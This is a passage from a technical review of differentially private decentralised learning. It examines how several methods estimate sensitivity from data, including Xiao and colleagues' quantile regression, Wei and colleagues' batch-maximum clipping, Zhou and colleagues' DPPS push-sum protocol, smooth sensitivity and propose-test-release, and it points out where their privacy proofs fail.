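| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.021 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.021 | 1.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.021 | 3.7 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 0.021 | 35 |

The omitted part is negligible at first but dominates later. If the machine calibrated its noise for ε = 1 at δ = 0.00001, the actual ε for the round in the fourth row would be about 4.3, even with noise in every direction of the message.

With 20,000 records and four features, random variation alone gives the gradient a length of about 0.007 at the true coefficients. The estimate is therefore adequate for this replacement until the model is about as accurate as the data allow, but becomes much too small if training continues. Training can easily go that far. In the noise-free convergence plots of Xiao and colleagues, the distance to the exact minimiser for the sample keeps shrinking after the error relative to the true coefficients has levelled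 off.

The estimate also takes R from the records the machine holds. If the longest feature vector in the table has length 3, the estimate allows for a change of at most 6‖g‖ in a person's entry, but a replacement vector of length 30 could change it by up to 33‖g‖. Setting a public limit on feature length in advance, and shortening longer vectors to fit it, would solve this problem.

### The step size

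The theorem defines Δ as the change in the outgoing vector, which already includes the step size η. But the machine adds the noise to the gradient and then multiplies the noisy gradient by η. The noise in the message therefore has standard deviation

η · Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε,

which is η times what the classical rule requires. Xiao and colleagues use step sizes of 0.003 to 0.01 in their convergence plots. If a machine knew the exact Δ and followed the theorem with η = 0.01, a nominal ε of 1 at δ = 0.00001 would really be about 300.

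The practical estimate leaves out η, which avoids this error in later rounds. The person's own entry changes by at most about η · 2R‖g‖, and the noise is proportional to the same quantity.

In the first round, the estimate does not match the sensitivity. The machine starts with z = Xβ⁽⁰⁾, so replacing a record can change that person's starting entry by up to 2R‖β⁽⁰⁾‖. The noise is scaled by η but this change is not, so with η = 0.01 the first message has a hundredth of the intended noise. If the machine starts from β⁽⁰⁾ = 0, the estimate is zero and the first message has no noise, although it already contains a gradient step. Xiao and colleagues also suggest starting from an estimate that each machine computes on its own data, but then β⁽⁰⁾ also depends on the private records, which the first-round estimate does not account for.

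### Noise in too few directions

A larger Δ would not repair the guarantee, because the noise has the wrong shape. Multiplying the gradient noise by −ηX gives the noise in the message, with covariance

η² · (2 ln(1.25/δ) · Δ²/ε²) · X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

The matrix X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ projects onto the column space of X, which is the set of all weighted sums of the machine's columns. If the machine holds four columns on 20,000 people, the noise lies in a four-dimensional subspace of a 20,000-dimensional space and has no component orthogonal to it.

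Suppose a clinic's data has a single column, blood pressure, and three of its patients have readings of 120, 150 and 180. The first message is Xb, where the number b combines the starting coefficient, the gradient step and the noise. If b is 0.013, the three entries are 1.56, 1.95 and 2.34. More noise would change b, but the entries would stay in the ratio 120 : 150 : 180. Anyone who knows the first patient's reading can therefore calculate the other two exactly.

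A machine with p columns reveals its table in the same way, but over several rounds. In later rounds, an observer who reads the whole transcript can subtract the previous z, which leaves −ηX times the noisy gradient. The noise makes these vectors point in different directions, so p messages are enough to determine the column space. If the observer also knows the features of p people whose feature vectors are linearly independent, they can use linear algebra to recover everyone else's. For four columns, four messages and four known people are enough.

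The theorem as printed therefore cannot hold. Suppose two tables X and X′ differ only in row i, and the remaining rows have full rank. Under X, the message (after subtracting the previous z, if there is one) always lies in the column space of X. Under X′, it has the form X′b, with b random. The unchanged rows determine b, so X′b lies in the column space of X only if x_i·b = x_i′·b. Because b contains Gaussian noise with a positive variance in every direction, this has probability zero. The definition of differential privacy then requires

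1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ,

which is false for every δ below 1, no matter how large ε is. This argument applies to every round in which the machine adds noise, and a message without noise is not private either.

The machine could fix this by adding independent noise of equal size to all n entries. It would also need a valid bound on Δ, which is easier to find than the theorem suggests. Suppose R is a public limit on the length of every feature vector, and A is the larger of τ and 1 − τ. Then the gradient has length at most AR. Holding the transcript fixed, the person's own entry changes by at most 2ηAR², and the other entries together by at most 2ηAR²/√n. This gives

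Δ ≤ 2ηAR² · √(1 + 1/n).

The first round satisfies the same bound if the machine starts from zero. For the median with R = 3, the bound is almost exactly 9η.

Even with a valid bound, the method is impractical. For a total of ε = 1 at δ = 0.00001 over eight rounds, the noise multiplier is 10.6, so every entry needs noise with a standard deviation of about 95η, while the gradient step changes an entry by at most 4.5η. The problem is that the message contains a separate number for each person. The noise has to hide that whole number, as in the older local model, so having 20,000 records on the machine does not help.

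### The simulations

Xiao and colleagues tested the private version with the practical estimate. They simulated 60 features, split evenly across 15 machines, and measured the prediction loss on a held-out tenth of the data. For median regression with 20,000 records and normal errors of constant variance, the average loss over 100 runs was 1.000 without privacy noise and 1.055 with it. A single machine using only its own four features had a loss of about 11.4, so joining the network reduced the loss far more than the noise increased it.

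This was the largest relative difference in the 36 settings they tested. In five of the settings, the noisy version had a slightly lower loss than the noise-free one. The absolute losses seem to include an unexplained scale factor. With standard normal errors, the average median loss of a perfect model is 0.40 regardless of sample size, but the reported losses halve whenever n doubles. A factor common to both versions would not affect their comparison.

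The loss rises so little because the noise is very small. For this design, the calibration gives gradient noise with a typical length of about 7% of the gradient's length. The noise shrinks with the gradient, so it hardly prevents the algorithm from reaching the noise-free solution. The accuracy results therefore reflect how little noise the machines added, but don't measure whether it was enough for privacy.

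### The budget behind the simulations

Xiao and colleagues state an overall privacy level of 0.5 for these runs. Within each round, they set

√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε = √((q + ln n)/(q ln n)),

where q is the number of features per machine. The formula comes from their analysis of how much noise the method can tolerate without losing statistical accuracy. The left side is the classical noise multiplier, so the formula fixes the noise without a choice of ε and δ. With q = 4 and n = 20,000, the multiplier is 0.592.

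If the estimate equals the true sensitivity and the noise covers every direction, the multiplier gives μ = 1/0.592 = 1.69 per round, which corresponds to ε of about 8.1 at δ = 0.00001. After a single round, an observer who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate may miss the record as little as 48% of the time.

In the theory of Xiao and colleagues, the number of rounds needed is of order ln(n/(q + ln n)), which is 7.3 here and rounds up to eight. Over eight rounds, μ rises to 4.77 and ε to about 31. The same observer could now miss the record less than 0.1% of the time. Actual runs may take much longer, because the theory leaves out constant factors and the step sizes are small. At 100 rounds, ε would exceed 200.

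| Guarantee at δ = 0.00001 | Noise multiplier per round | ε |
|---|---|---|
| One round as simulated | 0.592 | 8.1 |
| Eight rounds as simulated | 0.592 | 31 |
| One round at the stated level | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| Eight rounds at the stated level | 19.9 | 0.5 |

Eight rounds need about 34 times as much noise as the simulations used if the stated level of 0.5 covers the whole run, or about 12 times as much if it covers only one round.

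No choice of ε and δ that satisfies the theorem produces the noise in the simulations, so a larger δ does not reconcile the figures. The theorem requires ε ≤ 1, but putting ε = 1 and a multiplier of 0.592 into its formula gives δ = 1.05, which is impossible for a probability. A smaller ε makes δ even larger. The exact condition gives a valid δ for one round at ε = 0.5, but that δ is 0.50, so the guarantee could fail half the time.

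### Using the largest gradient in the batch

Another estimate uses the length of the longest single-record gradient instead of the length of the average gradient. In the earlier hospital example, the gradients at the true mean are 2 for short stays and −8 for long ones. They average to zero, so a rule that uses the average would add no noise there. The longest single-record gradient has length 8, so a rule that uses it would still add noise.

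*Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to training with a central server. Each participant computes a gradient for every record in a small batch and clips it to a constant bound C, separately for each layer of the network. The participant then sets the sensitivity S to the largest clipped length in the batch, so S is the smaller of C and the length of the longest gradient before clipping. The noise has standard deviation σS, where σ is the noise multiplier. An optional schedule lowers σ from 15 to 4.85 during training. In the pseudocode, C stays constant and only σ follows a schedule, although Zhu and colleagues describe the clipping bound as decaying.

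The table gives test accuracy in percent for handwritten digits after 100 rounds with σ = 6. Without privacy, accuracy was 98.0%.

| Clipping bound C | Noise scaled to C | Noise scaled to S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.4 | 94.5 |
| 4 | 95.6 | 97.9 |
| 16 | 69.5 | 97.6 |
| 32 | 24.8 | 97.6 |

When noise is scaled to S, the choice of C hardly matters once C is large enough, which saves a good deal of tuning. Wei and colleagues report the same ε, 0.82 at δ = 0.00001, for both methods. Their accounting uses σ, the number of rounds and the sampling rate, so it gives the same ε however small S becomes. That ε is valid only if S bounds the change a record can make.

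S can be smaller than the true sensitivity, because a record outside the batch may have a longer gradient than any record in it. In the hospital example with C = 20, S is 8 at the true mean. A new patient who stayed 60 days would have a gradient of −56, clipped to −20. The noise would be calibrated to a change of 8 when the actual change is 20. Once that patient is in the batch, S rises to 20 and the noise becomes 2.5 times as large, which an observer may be able to notice.

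The pseudocode has a safety margin that partly makes up for this. It adds noise with standard deviation σS to the average gradient, although averaging over the five records in each digit batch has already reduced one record's influence. For a network with three layers, replacing a record changes the average by at most 2√3 · C/5, or 0.69C, so the noise is sufficient if S is at least 0.69C. Accuracy barely changes between C = 4 and C = 32, which suggests that few gradients are much longer than 4. If S is about 4 when C is 32, the true noise multiplier is about 1.1 instead of 6.

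The privacy proof does not show that S bounds the gradients in both neighbouring batches, because it assumes this. It also assumes a strongly convex loss, but the experiments train neural networks. Wei and colleagues call the noise in the proof Gaussian, but its density is proportional to e^(−β‖u‖), and a Gaussian density has the square of the length in the exponent. The proof therefore covers a different kind of noise from the one in the algorithm.

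Wei and colleagues also ran attacks that try to reconstruct training images from gradients. The attacks had not succeeded against their method with the decaying σ after 300 attempts to refine the image, while images from unprotected training were recognisable within about 25. However, the attacks used gradients from the first local training step, when gradients are usually long and σ is at its highest, so the results provide no evidence about the last rounds, when S is smallest and an underestimate is most likely.

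### Measuring before or after the noise

Other methods set the clipping bound from gradient lengths, so the machine enforces the same bound it uses to calibrate the noise. *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* uses the median length as the bound. The method converged in 1,135 rounds, compared with 1,218 for its non-adaptive version and 1,041 without privacy. Clipping to the median limits every record's contribution, even if its gradient is extreme, but the median is computed from the raw gradients.

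*An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) moves the measurement to the server, which adjusts the clipping threshold using the lengths of the participants' updates. Each participant clips its update to the current threshold and adds noise in proportion to it. The usual proof applies if the server sets the next round's threshold using only updates that already contain noise, because the threshold is then a function of the transcript. This would also work without a server, since a machine can measure the noisy vectors it has already sent, but the measured length then includes the noise. In a message with 10,000 coordinates, noise of standard deviation 1 has a length of about 100, which can easily hide a gradient of length 1.

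## Can the machines agree on a sensitivity estimate by exchanging single numbers?

The estimates so far use only what one machine can measure alone. Zhou, Xue and Chen (2026) use numbers from every machine in *Differentially Private Perturbed Push-Sum Protocol and Its Application in Non-Convex Optimization*. In each round of their protocol, DPPS, every machine computes one number and broadcasts it, and all machines use the largest as the sensitivity. This adds little overhead, and the estimate stayed above the quantity it was meant to bound in every run they plotted. However, that quantity is the distance between different machines' parameters rather than the effect of one record, and the proof of the bound contains an error.

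### Averaging over one-way links

DPPS builds on push-sum, the method that Dyn-D²P uses to correct averages when links are one-way. Each machine splits its value between itself and its recipients, and splits a scalar that starts at 1 in the same proportions. Dividing the value by the scalar corrects for some machines ending up with a larger share than others.

Suppose two machines start with 12 and 6. In each round, the first keeps half of what it has and sends half, while the second keeps three quarters and sends a quarter. Their values settle at 6 and 12, and their scalars at 2/3 and 4/3. Dividing each machine's value by its scalar gives 9, the mean of 12 and 6.

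*Distributed optimization over time-varying directed graphs* (Nedić and Olshevsky, 2013) showed that the machines' values still approach one another if each machine adds its own perturbation in every round, as long as the perturbations shrink to zero. If the perturbations are gradient steps, the protocol trains a model. *DP-CSGP* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of training with compressed messages.

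*Optimizing Stochastic Gradient Push under Broadcast Communications* (Nguyen and He, 2026) explains that push-sum normally requires only that the weights each machine sends sum to one. DPPS also requires the weights each machine receives to sum to one. The scalar then stays at 1 and corrects nothing, so DPPS gives up much of push-sum's flexibility.

### One number per machine

In each round, machine i adds an update u_i, such as a gradient step, to its parameters. It then computes its estimate

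S_i ← λS_i + 2c(‖u_i‖₁ + λ‖z_i‖₁).

Here z_i is the noise the machine added in the previous round, and ‖·‖₁ is the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. The decay factor λ < 1 represents the effect of averaging, and c is a constant. In the first round, the estimate is 2c times the sum of the norms of the starting parameters and the update.

Each machine broadcasts its sensitivity estimate S_i and sets S to the largest estimate in the network. It then adds Laplace noise of scale γ_n·S/b to every coordinate of its message, where γ_n and b are settings, and sends the result to its neighbours. For a message with l1 sensitivity S, Laplace noise of scale S/ε gives ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, so the privacy budget per round is ε = b/γ_n.

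In this example, three machines start from zero with c = 0.78 and λ = 0.55. They share 100 parameters at ε = 100 per round. This is a very weak privacy guarantee, but it keeps the arithmetic simple because the noise then has a typical l1 norm of S.

| Round | Update norms | Estimates | Shared S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 | 1.56, 0.78, 0.31 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 0.5, 1.0, 0.2 | 2.98, 3.33, 1.82 | 3.33 |
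| 3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 4.80, 5.00, 4.17 | 5.00 |

The second machine's estimate in round 2, for example, is 0.55 × 0.78 + 1.56 × (1.0 + 0.55 × 1.56) = 3.33. By round 3 the updates are small, but the noise from earlier rounds has more than tripled S.

A Gaussian version would use Euclidean norms throughout, use values of c and λ proved for that norm, and set the noise's standard deviation to S times the noise multiplier. An l1 sensitivity estimate is also valid for the Euclidean norm, because a vector's Euclidean length never exceeds its l1 norm. But with d parameters, the estimate can be too large by a factor of √d, which is about 89 for 7,840 parameters.

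### Comparing machines instead of datasets

Zhou and colleagues treat the network as a database. A query is a list of machines, and its answer is those machines' current parameters. Two queries are neighbours if they differ in one machine. The sensitivity is therefore the largest l1 distance between any two machines' parameters. They call this the real sensitivity.

This definition keeps the data fixed and changes the query, which is the reverse of the usual definition. At best, noise set this way makes it hard to tell which machine sent a message, and the recipient normally knows that anyway. Suppose three hospitals each hold the single parameter 7. The distance between their parameters is zero, so this definition requires no noise, and each hospital can send exactly 7. If replacing one patient would have changed a hospital's parameter to 8, sending 7 reveals which version of the data the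 hospital holds.

The effect of replacing one record is easy to bound in PartPSP, the training method that Zhou and colleagues build on DPPS. The update is the step size η times a gradient that the machine has clipped to l1 norm C. The clipping is per batch, so replacing one record changes the update by at most 2ηC. If the starting parameters are public, the rest of the message is a function of the transcript.

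Clipping gives an l1 sensitivity of 2ηC in every round, even if the machine's entire dataset is replaced. PartPSP's private layers are a hidden state, but clipping limits the update whatever their values. The bound 2ηC is known before training starts, so the machines don't need to exchange anything to agree on it.

The DPPS estimate can be larger or smaller than this bound. When all machines have just adopted the same parameters and the estimate restarts from zero, it is at most 1.56ηC, which is too small to cover every replacement of a record. In later rounds, accumulated noise can make the estimate far larger than necessary.

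### Noise that raises the next estimate

Laplace noise of scale S/ε in each of d coordinates has a typical l1 norm of dS/ε. The recursion therefore multiplies the old estimate by about

λ(1 + 2cd/ε)

in each round, before adding the new update. The estimate stays bounded only if this factor is below 1. With c = 0.78 and λ = 0.55, this requires ε of at least 1.9 for each shared parameter, or about 15,000 per round for a layer with 7,840 parameters. At ε = 1, the estimate would grow about 6,700-fold in every round.

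Gaussian noise would reduce the growth but not stop it. Its Euclidean length is about √d times its standard deviation, so with the same c and λ, the factor at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 is about 280.

A privacy guarantee for one record would avoid this feedback, because earlier noise is part of the transcript and is therefore the same whichever record the machine holds. Earlier noise matters in DPPS only because it pushes different machines' parameters apart.

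Zhou and colleagues recognise that the accumulated noise has no upper bound and use two remedies. The first is periodic synchronisation, in which all machines adopt the same noisy parameters, which reduces the distances between them to zero and restarts the estimate. In their sensitivity experiments, the machines synchronise every four or five rounds. Each synchronisation requires communication across the whole network, which removes part of the advantage of working only with neighbours.

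The second remedy is to share fewer parameters. In PartPSP, the machines exchange only some layers of the model, and each trains the remaining layers on its own data. With fewer shared parameters, the noise has a smaller total norm, so the next estimate is smaller. In one test network with three layers of 7,840 parameters each, sharing one layer instead of two reduced the peak sensitivity from above 800 to below 300. Halving the number of shared parameters cut the peak by more than half, as expected from the feedback.

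### Estimated and real sensitivity

The experiments compared the estimate with the real sensitivity on ten machines, using the three-layer network trained on handwritten digits and a ResNet-18 trained on clothing images. They used two communication layouts, 2-Out and EXP. In both, each machine sends to itself and to one other machine. In 2-Out this is the next machine in a ring, and in EXP it is the machine 1, 2, 4 or 8 places ahead, depending on the round.

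In every plotted run, the estimate was slightly above the real sensitivity. Its general form also agrees with measurements of training without privacy noise. *Stochastic Gradient Push for Distributed Deep Learning* (2018) tracked how far 16 machines' parameters were from their mean. The distance was greater on a sparse network than on a dense one, and it fell about tenfold each time the step size fell tenfold.

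The constants are harder to justify. All plotted comparisons used c = 0.78, and a later experiment used 0.95. In the plotted comparisons, λ was 0.55 for the digit network with one shared layer and 0.62 with two, and 0.53 and 0.70 for the ResNet. In theory, λ depends on the network of links and not on the model, but here it changes with the model and stays the same when the links change. Zhou and colleagues call the constants hyperparameters and don't derive their values, which look tuned to keep the estimate just above the real sensitivity. Tuning them this way requires access to every machine's noise-free parameters.

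An example with two machines shows that c = 0.78 is too small for a guarantee. If the machines start from the same parameters and one makes an update of 1 and the other an update of −1, their parameters end up 2 apart, but the estimate is 1.56. A general bound needs c to be at least 1.

The chosen values of λ are also too small for the ring. In Nedić and Olshevsky's theory, λ for regular networks like this one can equal the second-largest singular value of the mixing matrix, which is 0.951 for ten machines. If the machines' parameters vary smoothly around the ring, four averaging steps leave 82% of the difference between them. Setting λ = 0.55 amounts to assuming that only 9% is left.

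Such cases may be rare in training, because machines with similar data tend to make similar updates, and independent noise partly cancels when the machines average it. The plots, which compare real and estimated values in a few runs, are therefore useful evidence about typical runs but cannot establish a worst-case bound.

Zhou and colleagues suggest reusing constants from smaller networks in large ones, because the average real sensitivity hardly changed with network size when each machine had few neighbours. However, the worst case does change with network size. On a ring of 100 machines, the singular value is 0.9995, so some differences hardly shrink from one round to the next.

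### The cancelled row

The proof that S bounds the real sensitivity compares each machine's parameters before and after averaging. With all the correction scalars equal to 1, machine i's new parameters are

y_i = Σ w_ij s_j,

where s_j are machine j's parameters before averaging. Since the weights sum to one, this equation can also be written as Σ w_ij y_i = Σ w_ij s_j. Zhou and colleagues then cancel the row of weights from both sides and conclude that s_j = y_i for every machine j.

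This step is invalid because different numbers can have the same weighted average. Suppose two machines hold 0 and 10 and weight both numbers equally, so each holds 5 after averaging. Cancelling the weights would imply that 0 = 5 and 10 = 5. If the step were valid, all machines would always hold the same parameters, and the real sensitivity would be zero.

The proof uses this false equality to drop the distance between a machine's parameters before and after averaging. This leaves the claim that two machines' parameters are never farther apart than twice the largest distance between an averaged vector and the mean. In the example, both averages equal the mean, so the claimed bound is 0, but the machines' parameters are 10 apart.

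The rest of the proof relies on a theorem from *Asynchronous Gradient-Push* (Assran and Rabbat, 2018). For a ring of ten machines, the theorem's upper limit on the constant corresponding to c is more than 2,000, so it doesn't support the value 0.78. As printed, the theorem also bounds a machine's distance from the mean using only that machine's own starting value and perturbations. If a machine started at zero and never made an update, its value would have to equal the mean, whatever values the other machines held. Nedić and Olshevsky's convergence bound instead uses the sum of the starting norms of all machines.

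Taking the largest S_i helps with this, but not completely, because different machines may make the largest update in different rounds. A valid bound is possible if the machines broadcast their update norms and noise norms separately:

S ← λS + 2(max ‖u_i‖₁ + λ · max ‖z_i‖₁).

Here λ must be the largest fraction of the distance between machines that can remain after one averaging step. On the ring of ten, λ is 1, because machines on opposite sides receive from entirely different senders. S then grows until the next synchronisation. With this λ, the bound on the distance between machines holds, but it still does not protect a record.

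### Accuracy with the real sensitivity

Zhou and colleagues compared two versions of PartPSP with a method that shares every parameter and with PEDFL, an earlier decentralised method that also uses Laplace noise. The table gives test accuracy in percent on the EXP network, for b = 3 and without noise. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, and the model used for them is a vision transformer.

| Method | Digits, b = 3 | Digits, no noise | Clothing, b = 3 | Clothing, no noise | Photographs, b = 3 | Photographs, no noise |
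|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartPSP, fewest layers shared | 48.08 | 89.66 | 82.73 | 88.01 | 71.78 | 76.98 |
| PartPSP, more layers shared | 18.84 | 88.85 | 81.60 | 87.33 | 29.47 | 78.45 |
| All parameters shared | 29.78 | 81.55 | 71.65 | 90.18 | 19.43 | 78.65 |
| PEDFL | 44.17 | 84.36 | 51.30 | 72.53 | 24.93 | 75.46 |

Across all networks and privacy settings, sharing the fewest layers gave the best result in 33 of 36 comparisons with noise. However, all these runs scaled the noise to the real sensitivity, which no machine could know in practice. The table therefore does not measure the protocol's accuracy when it uses its own sensitivity estimate.

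In a smaller experiment, replacing the real sensitivity with the estimate reduced accuracy on the digits by an average of 5.8 percentage points over four settings. On the clothing images, the average loss was 0.3 points. These losses are modest for a method that adds more noise than the real sensitivity requires.

The noisy exchange may also contribute little to some of the results. On the clothing images, PartPSP with the fewest shared layers reached between 82.7% and 82.9% on the EXP network for b = 1, 2 and 3, so tripling b barely changed the result. Each machine trains most of the model alone, and Zhou and colleagues do not include a baseline with no exchange.

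The method has the advantage of adding little running time. When every parameter was shared, the estimate and the noise together added about 17% on average compared with unprotected training. On the EXP network, sharing only the first part of the ResNet more than offset this increase, cutting training time from 875 seconds to 146. But finding the largest estimate can cause delays when machines communicate only with their neighbours. On a one-way ring of ten, a number takes nine steps to reach every machine, and no machine can add its noise until then.

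### A budget that grows with the run

Under the privacy theorem, ε in each round is the setting b divided by γ_n. The convergence theorem requires γ_n to shrink in proportion to 1/T for a run of T rounds. With b = 1 and γ_n = 1/T, a run of 1,000 rounds has ε = 1,000 per round and, under basic composition, a total ε of one million.

To keep ε constant in each round, b must shrink along with γ_n. The convergence bound contains a noise term proportional to dS²/(b²√T), which vanishes in long runs if b and S are constant. If b shrinks as 1/T, it grows as T^1.5, so the theorem no longer shows that training converges. Keeping the total ε constant would require even more noise. The theorem also assumes that S stays below a fixed limit, but feedback from the noise can push S above it.

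The reported peaks suggest that ε was large in the experiments too. The comparison of real and estimated sensitivity used b = 5. Suppose each update to the single shared layer had an l1 norm of only 0.01. ε would then have to be at least about 600 per round for the estimate to stay below 300 over five rounds, because a smaller ε would make the noise grow too quickly. Larger updates would require a larger ε.

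### What the broadcast numbers reveal

The machines add no noise to the numbers they broadcast. Whenever the estimate restarts from zero, S_i is exactly 2c‖u_i‖₁. In the first round, it is that amount plus a term for the starting parameters. If those parameters are public, anyone who knows c can calculate the exact norm of the update.

An observer who knows every record except one, and has two candidates for the last, could calculate the norm for each candidate and check which matches the broadcast number. In PartPSP, the observer may not know the private layers or which records were in the batch, but the guarantee cannot depend on that. Whenever two neighbouring datasets produce different norms, an observer can use the broadcast number to tell them apart with certainty, which rules out differential privacy. The shared maximum also reveals private information, because it sets the size of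 everyone's noise.

Later numbers also contain the norm of the previous round's noise. The observer can subtract λ times the old estimate to obtain ‖u_i‖₁ + λ‖z_i‖₁. If the machine has clipped its gradient, ‖u_i‖₁ equals ηC, so the observer can calculate the norm of the noise. If the machines share only one parameter, this leaves two possible values for the previous update. The norm reveals much less about each parameter when there are thousands, but the privacy proof does not account for this leak.

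Adding noise to the broadcast numbers could protect them, but each machine would first need a sensitivity bound for its own number. In PartPSP, clipping provides that bound, and it also provides 2ηC, which makes the broadcast unnecessary.

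## Does the privacy guarantee hold when the sensitivity is estimated from the data?

A sensitivity estimate computed from private records may be too small, like the estimates based on the current gradient and on broadcast numbers. It also changes when a record changes, so the amount of noise can reveal that record even if the estimate is large enough. Some methods solve both problems and keep the full (ε, δ) guarantee, but they usually need more noise, more records or harder calculations. Others give a weaker guarantee that covers only typical data or one particular record.

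### How the amount of noise reveals a record

*Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011) demonstrates the leak with a median. Suppose a hospital reports the median stay of seven patients, and stays can last from 0 to 100 days. In dataset D, five patients stayed 0 days and two stayed 100. The median is 0, and replacing any one record leaves it at 0, so the local sensitivity is 0. Dataset D′ is the same except that one of the zeros is now 100. Its median is also 0, but changing another zero to 100 would move the median to 100, so the local sensitivity is 100.

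The median is 0 in both D and D′, so only the noise can reveal which dataset the hospital holds. If the hospital scales Gaussian noise to the local sensitivity with a multiplier of 3.73, it adds no noise to the median of D, but noise with a standard deviation of 373 to the median of D′. A nonzero answer therefore proves that the data are D′. D′ gives a nonzero answer with probability 1, so the guarantee fails for every ε and every δ below 1.

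Setting a minimum amount of noise does not solve the problem. Suppose two neighbouring datasets give the same noise-free message, but the noise is 2.5 times as large for one of them, as in the earlier example where the longest gradient in a batch rose from 8 to 20. If the message is a single number, the smallest valid δ at ε = 1 is 0.30, because values far from the centre are much more likely with the larger noise.

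An observer can detect much smaller differences in σ when messages are long. Gaussian noise in d coordinates has a length of about σ√d, which typically varies by only about 0.7σ. With 10,000 coordinates and σ = 1, the length is about 100. If replacing a record raises σ by 5%, the length rises to about 105. An observer who knows the two candidate datasets can subtract the noise-free message and use the length of the remainder to identify the dataset, with an error rate of about 3 in 10,000. A machine that scales its noise to the length of its raw gradient can leak information this way even in rounds when it adds more noise than necessary.

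### Smooth sensitivity

Nissim and colleagues replace the local sensitivity with a larger number that changes slowly from one dataset to the next. A function S is a β-smooth upper bound if it meets two conditions:

- S(D) is at least the local sensitivity at D, for every dataset D.
- S(D) ≤ e^β · S(D′) for every pair of neighbouring datasets.

The smallest function that meets both is the smooth sensitivity,

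S\*(D) = max over D″ of LS(D″) · e^(−βk),

where LS is the local sensitivity and k is the number of records in which D and D″ differ. A dataset with high local sensitivity therefore affects the noise for all other datasets, but less so the farther away they are.

Replacing k records can put the median at the edge of a gap that spans k + 1 of the original spacings between records. For each k, the machine finds the widest such gap near the middle and multiplies its width by e^(−βk). It then takes the maximum over all k. An algorithm from Nissim and colleagues does this in time proportional to n log n.

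Suppose a hospital has 1,001 patients whose stays range from 0 to 100 days in steps of 0.1 days. The global sensitivity of the median is 100 days and the local sensitivity is 0.1 days. The table shows the noise that smooth sensitivity requires for ε = 1, with δ = 0.00001 for the Laplace and Gaussian rows.

| Noise distribution | Guarantee | Largest β | S\* in days | Standard deviation of the noise in days |
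|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density proportional to 1/(1 + z⁴) | ε, with δ = 0 | ε/10 = 0.1 | 0.41 | 4.1 |
| Laplace | (ε, δ) | ε/(2 ln(2/δ)) = 0.041 | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| Gaussian | (ε, δ) | ε/(4(1 + ln(2/δ))) = 0.019 | 1.98 | 49 |

All three are improvements on Gaussian noise scaled to the global sensitivity, which would have a standard deviation of 373 days.

Changing a record can change the message, which shifts the noise distribution, and the noise scale, which stretches it. The distribution must therefore change little when it is shifted or stretched. Heavy-tailed distributions tolerate stretching well. Gaussian tails fall off so fast that a slight stretch greatly changes the odds of extreme values, so β must be small and δ must be above zero. The Gaussian standard deviation is 5√(2 ln(2/δ)) · S\*/ε, and these constants are far from tight. The proof also drops a small factor for Gaussian noise,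 so at ε = 1 it establishes a δ 1.32 times the stated one.

For a message with d coordinates, the permitted β for Gaussian noise is ε/(4(d + ln(2/δ))), or 0.000025 for d = 10,000 and ε = 1. Replacing all the records on a machine that holds 1,000 can produce any other dataset of that size, so the machine's smooth sensitivity is at least e^(−0.025), or 97.5%, of the global sensitivity. A sharper calculation would allow a β of about 0.0008. The smooth sensitivity could then fall to 45% of the global value, but the noise must also hide the change in its own scale, which would cancel most of that reduction. Smooth sensitivity is therefore of little use for neural networks, which usually have far more parameters than a machine has records. *Differentially Private and Scalable Estimation of the Network Principal Component* (2025) reports a similar result for a vector that describes a network, where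 smooth sensitivity gave no tangible improvement over global sensitivity.

Smooth sensitivity can also be hard to compute, since it depends on the local sensitivity of every possible dataset. For some functions, computing it is NP-hard. An approximation is safe only if it is also a smooth upper bound on the local sensitivity. One way to get such a bound is to compute the local sensitivity only for datasets that differ from the actual one in fewer than k₀ records, and to use the global sensitivity for the rest.

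### Smooth sensitivity in distributed estimation

*Differentially Private Distributed Estimation and Learning* (Papachristou and Rahimian, 2023) uses smooth sensitivity in a network whose participants estimate an average, such as average household electricity consumption. In the version for fixed data, each participant adds noise once, to its starting value, and the network then repeatedly averages the noisy values. This averaging is post-processing, so the privacy loss does not grow with the number of rounds. Two readings count as neighbours only if they differ by at most one unit, which is a narrow definition.

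Papachristou and Rahimian use Laplace noise scaled to the global sensitivity when it is finite and to the smooth sensitivity otherwise. In their example, each participant shares the logarithm of a reading s. The logarithm changes without limit as s approaches zero, so the global sensitivity is infinite. They calculate a smooth sensitivity of 1/(eβs), with β as in the Laplace row of the table.

This formula is not a smooth upper bound. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise scales of neighbouring readings may differ by at most 4%, but the formula adds eleven times as much noise to a reading of 0.1 as to a reading of 1.1. For that pair, the true δ at ε = 1 is about 0.65. The correct smooth sensitivity is infinite for every s, because every reading is a finite number of steps from zero. A public minimum would solve the problem. If participants raise all readings below 1 to 1, a change of one unit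 moves the logarithm by at most ln 2 (about 0.69), and ordinary Laplace noise is enough.

### Propose, test, release

Dwork and Lei introduced another solution in 2009, called propose-test-release. The machine checks privately whether a proposed bound is safe for its data before using it:

1. The machine proposes a sensitivity bound b without using its private records.
2. It finds the smallest number of records it would have to replace to reach a dataset whose local sensitivity exceeds b. It adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε₁ to this distance.
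3. If the noisy distance exceeds ln(1/(2δ₁))/ε₁, the machine releases its message with enough noise to be (ε₂, δ₂)-private for sensitivity b. Otherwise it releases only the fact that the test failed.

The distance changes by at most 1 between neighbouring datasets, as *Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic* (2014) explains, so the noise in step 2 makes the test ε₁-private. If b is at least the local sensitivity, the noise in step 3 is sufficient. If b is too small, the true distance is zero, and the test passes with probability at most δ₁. The whole procedure is therefore (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-differentially private. *Average-Case Averages* (2019) notes that δ cannot be zero here, because a noisy test can always pass by mistake.

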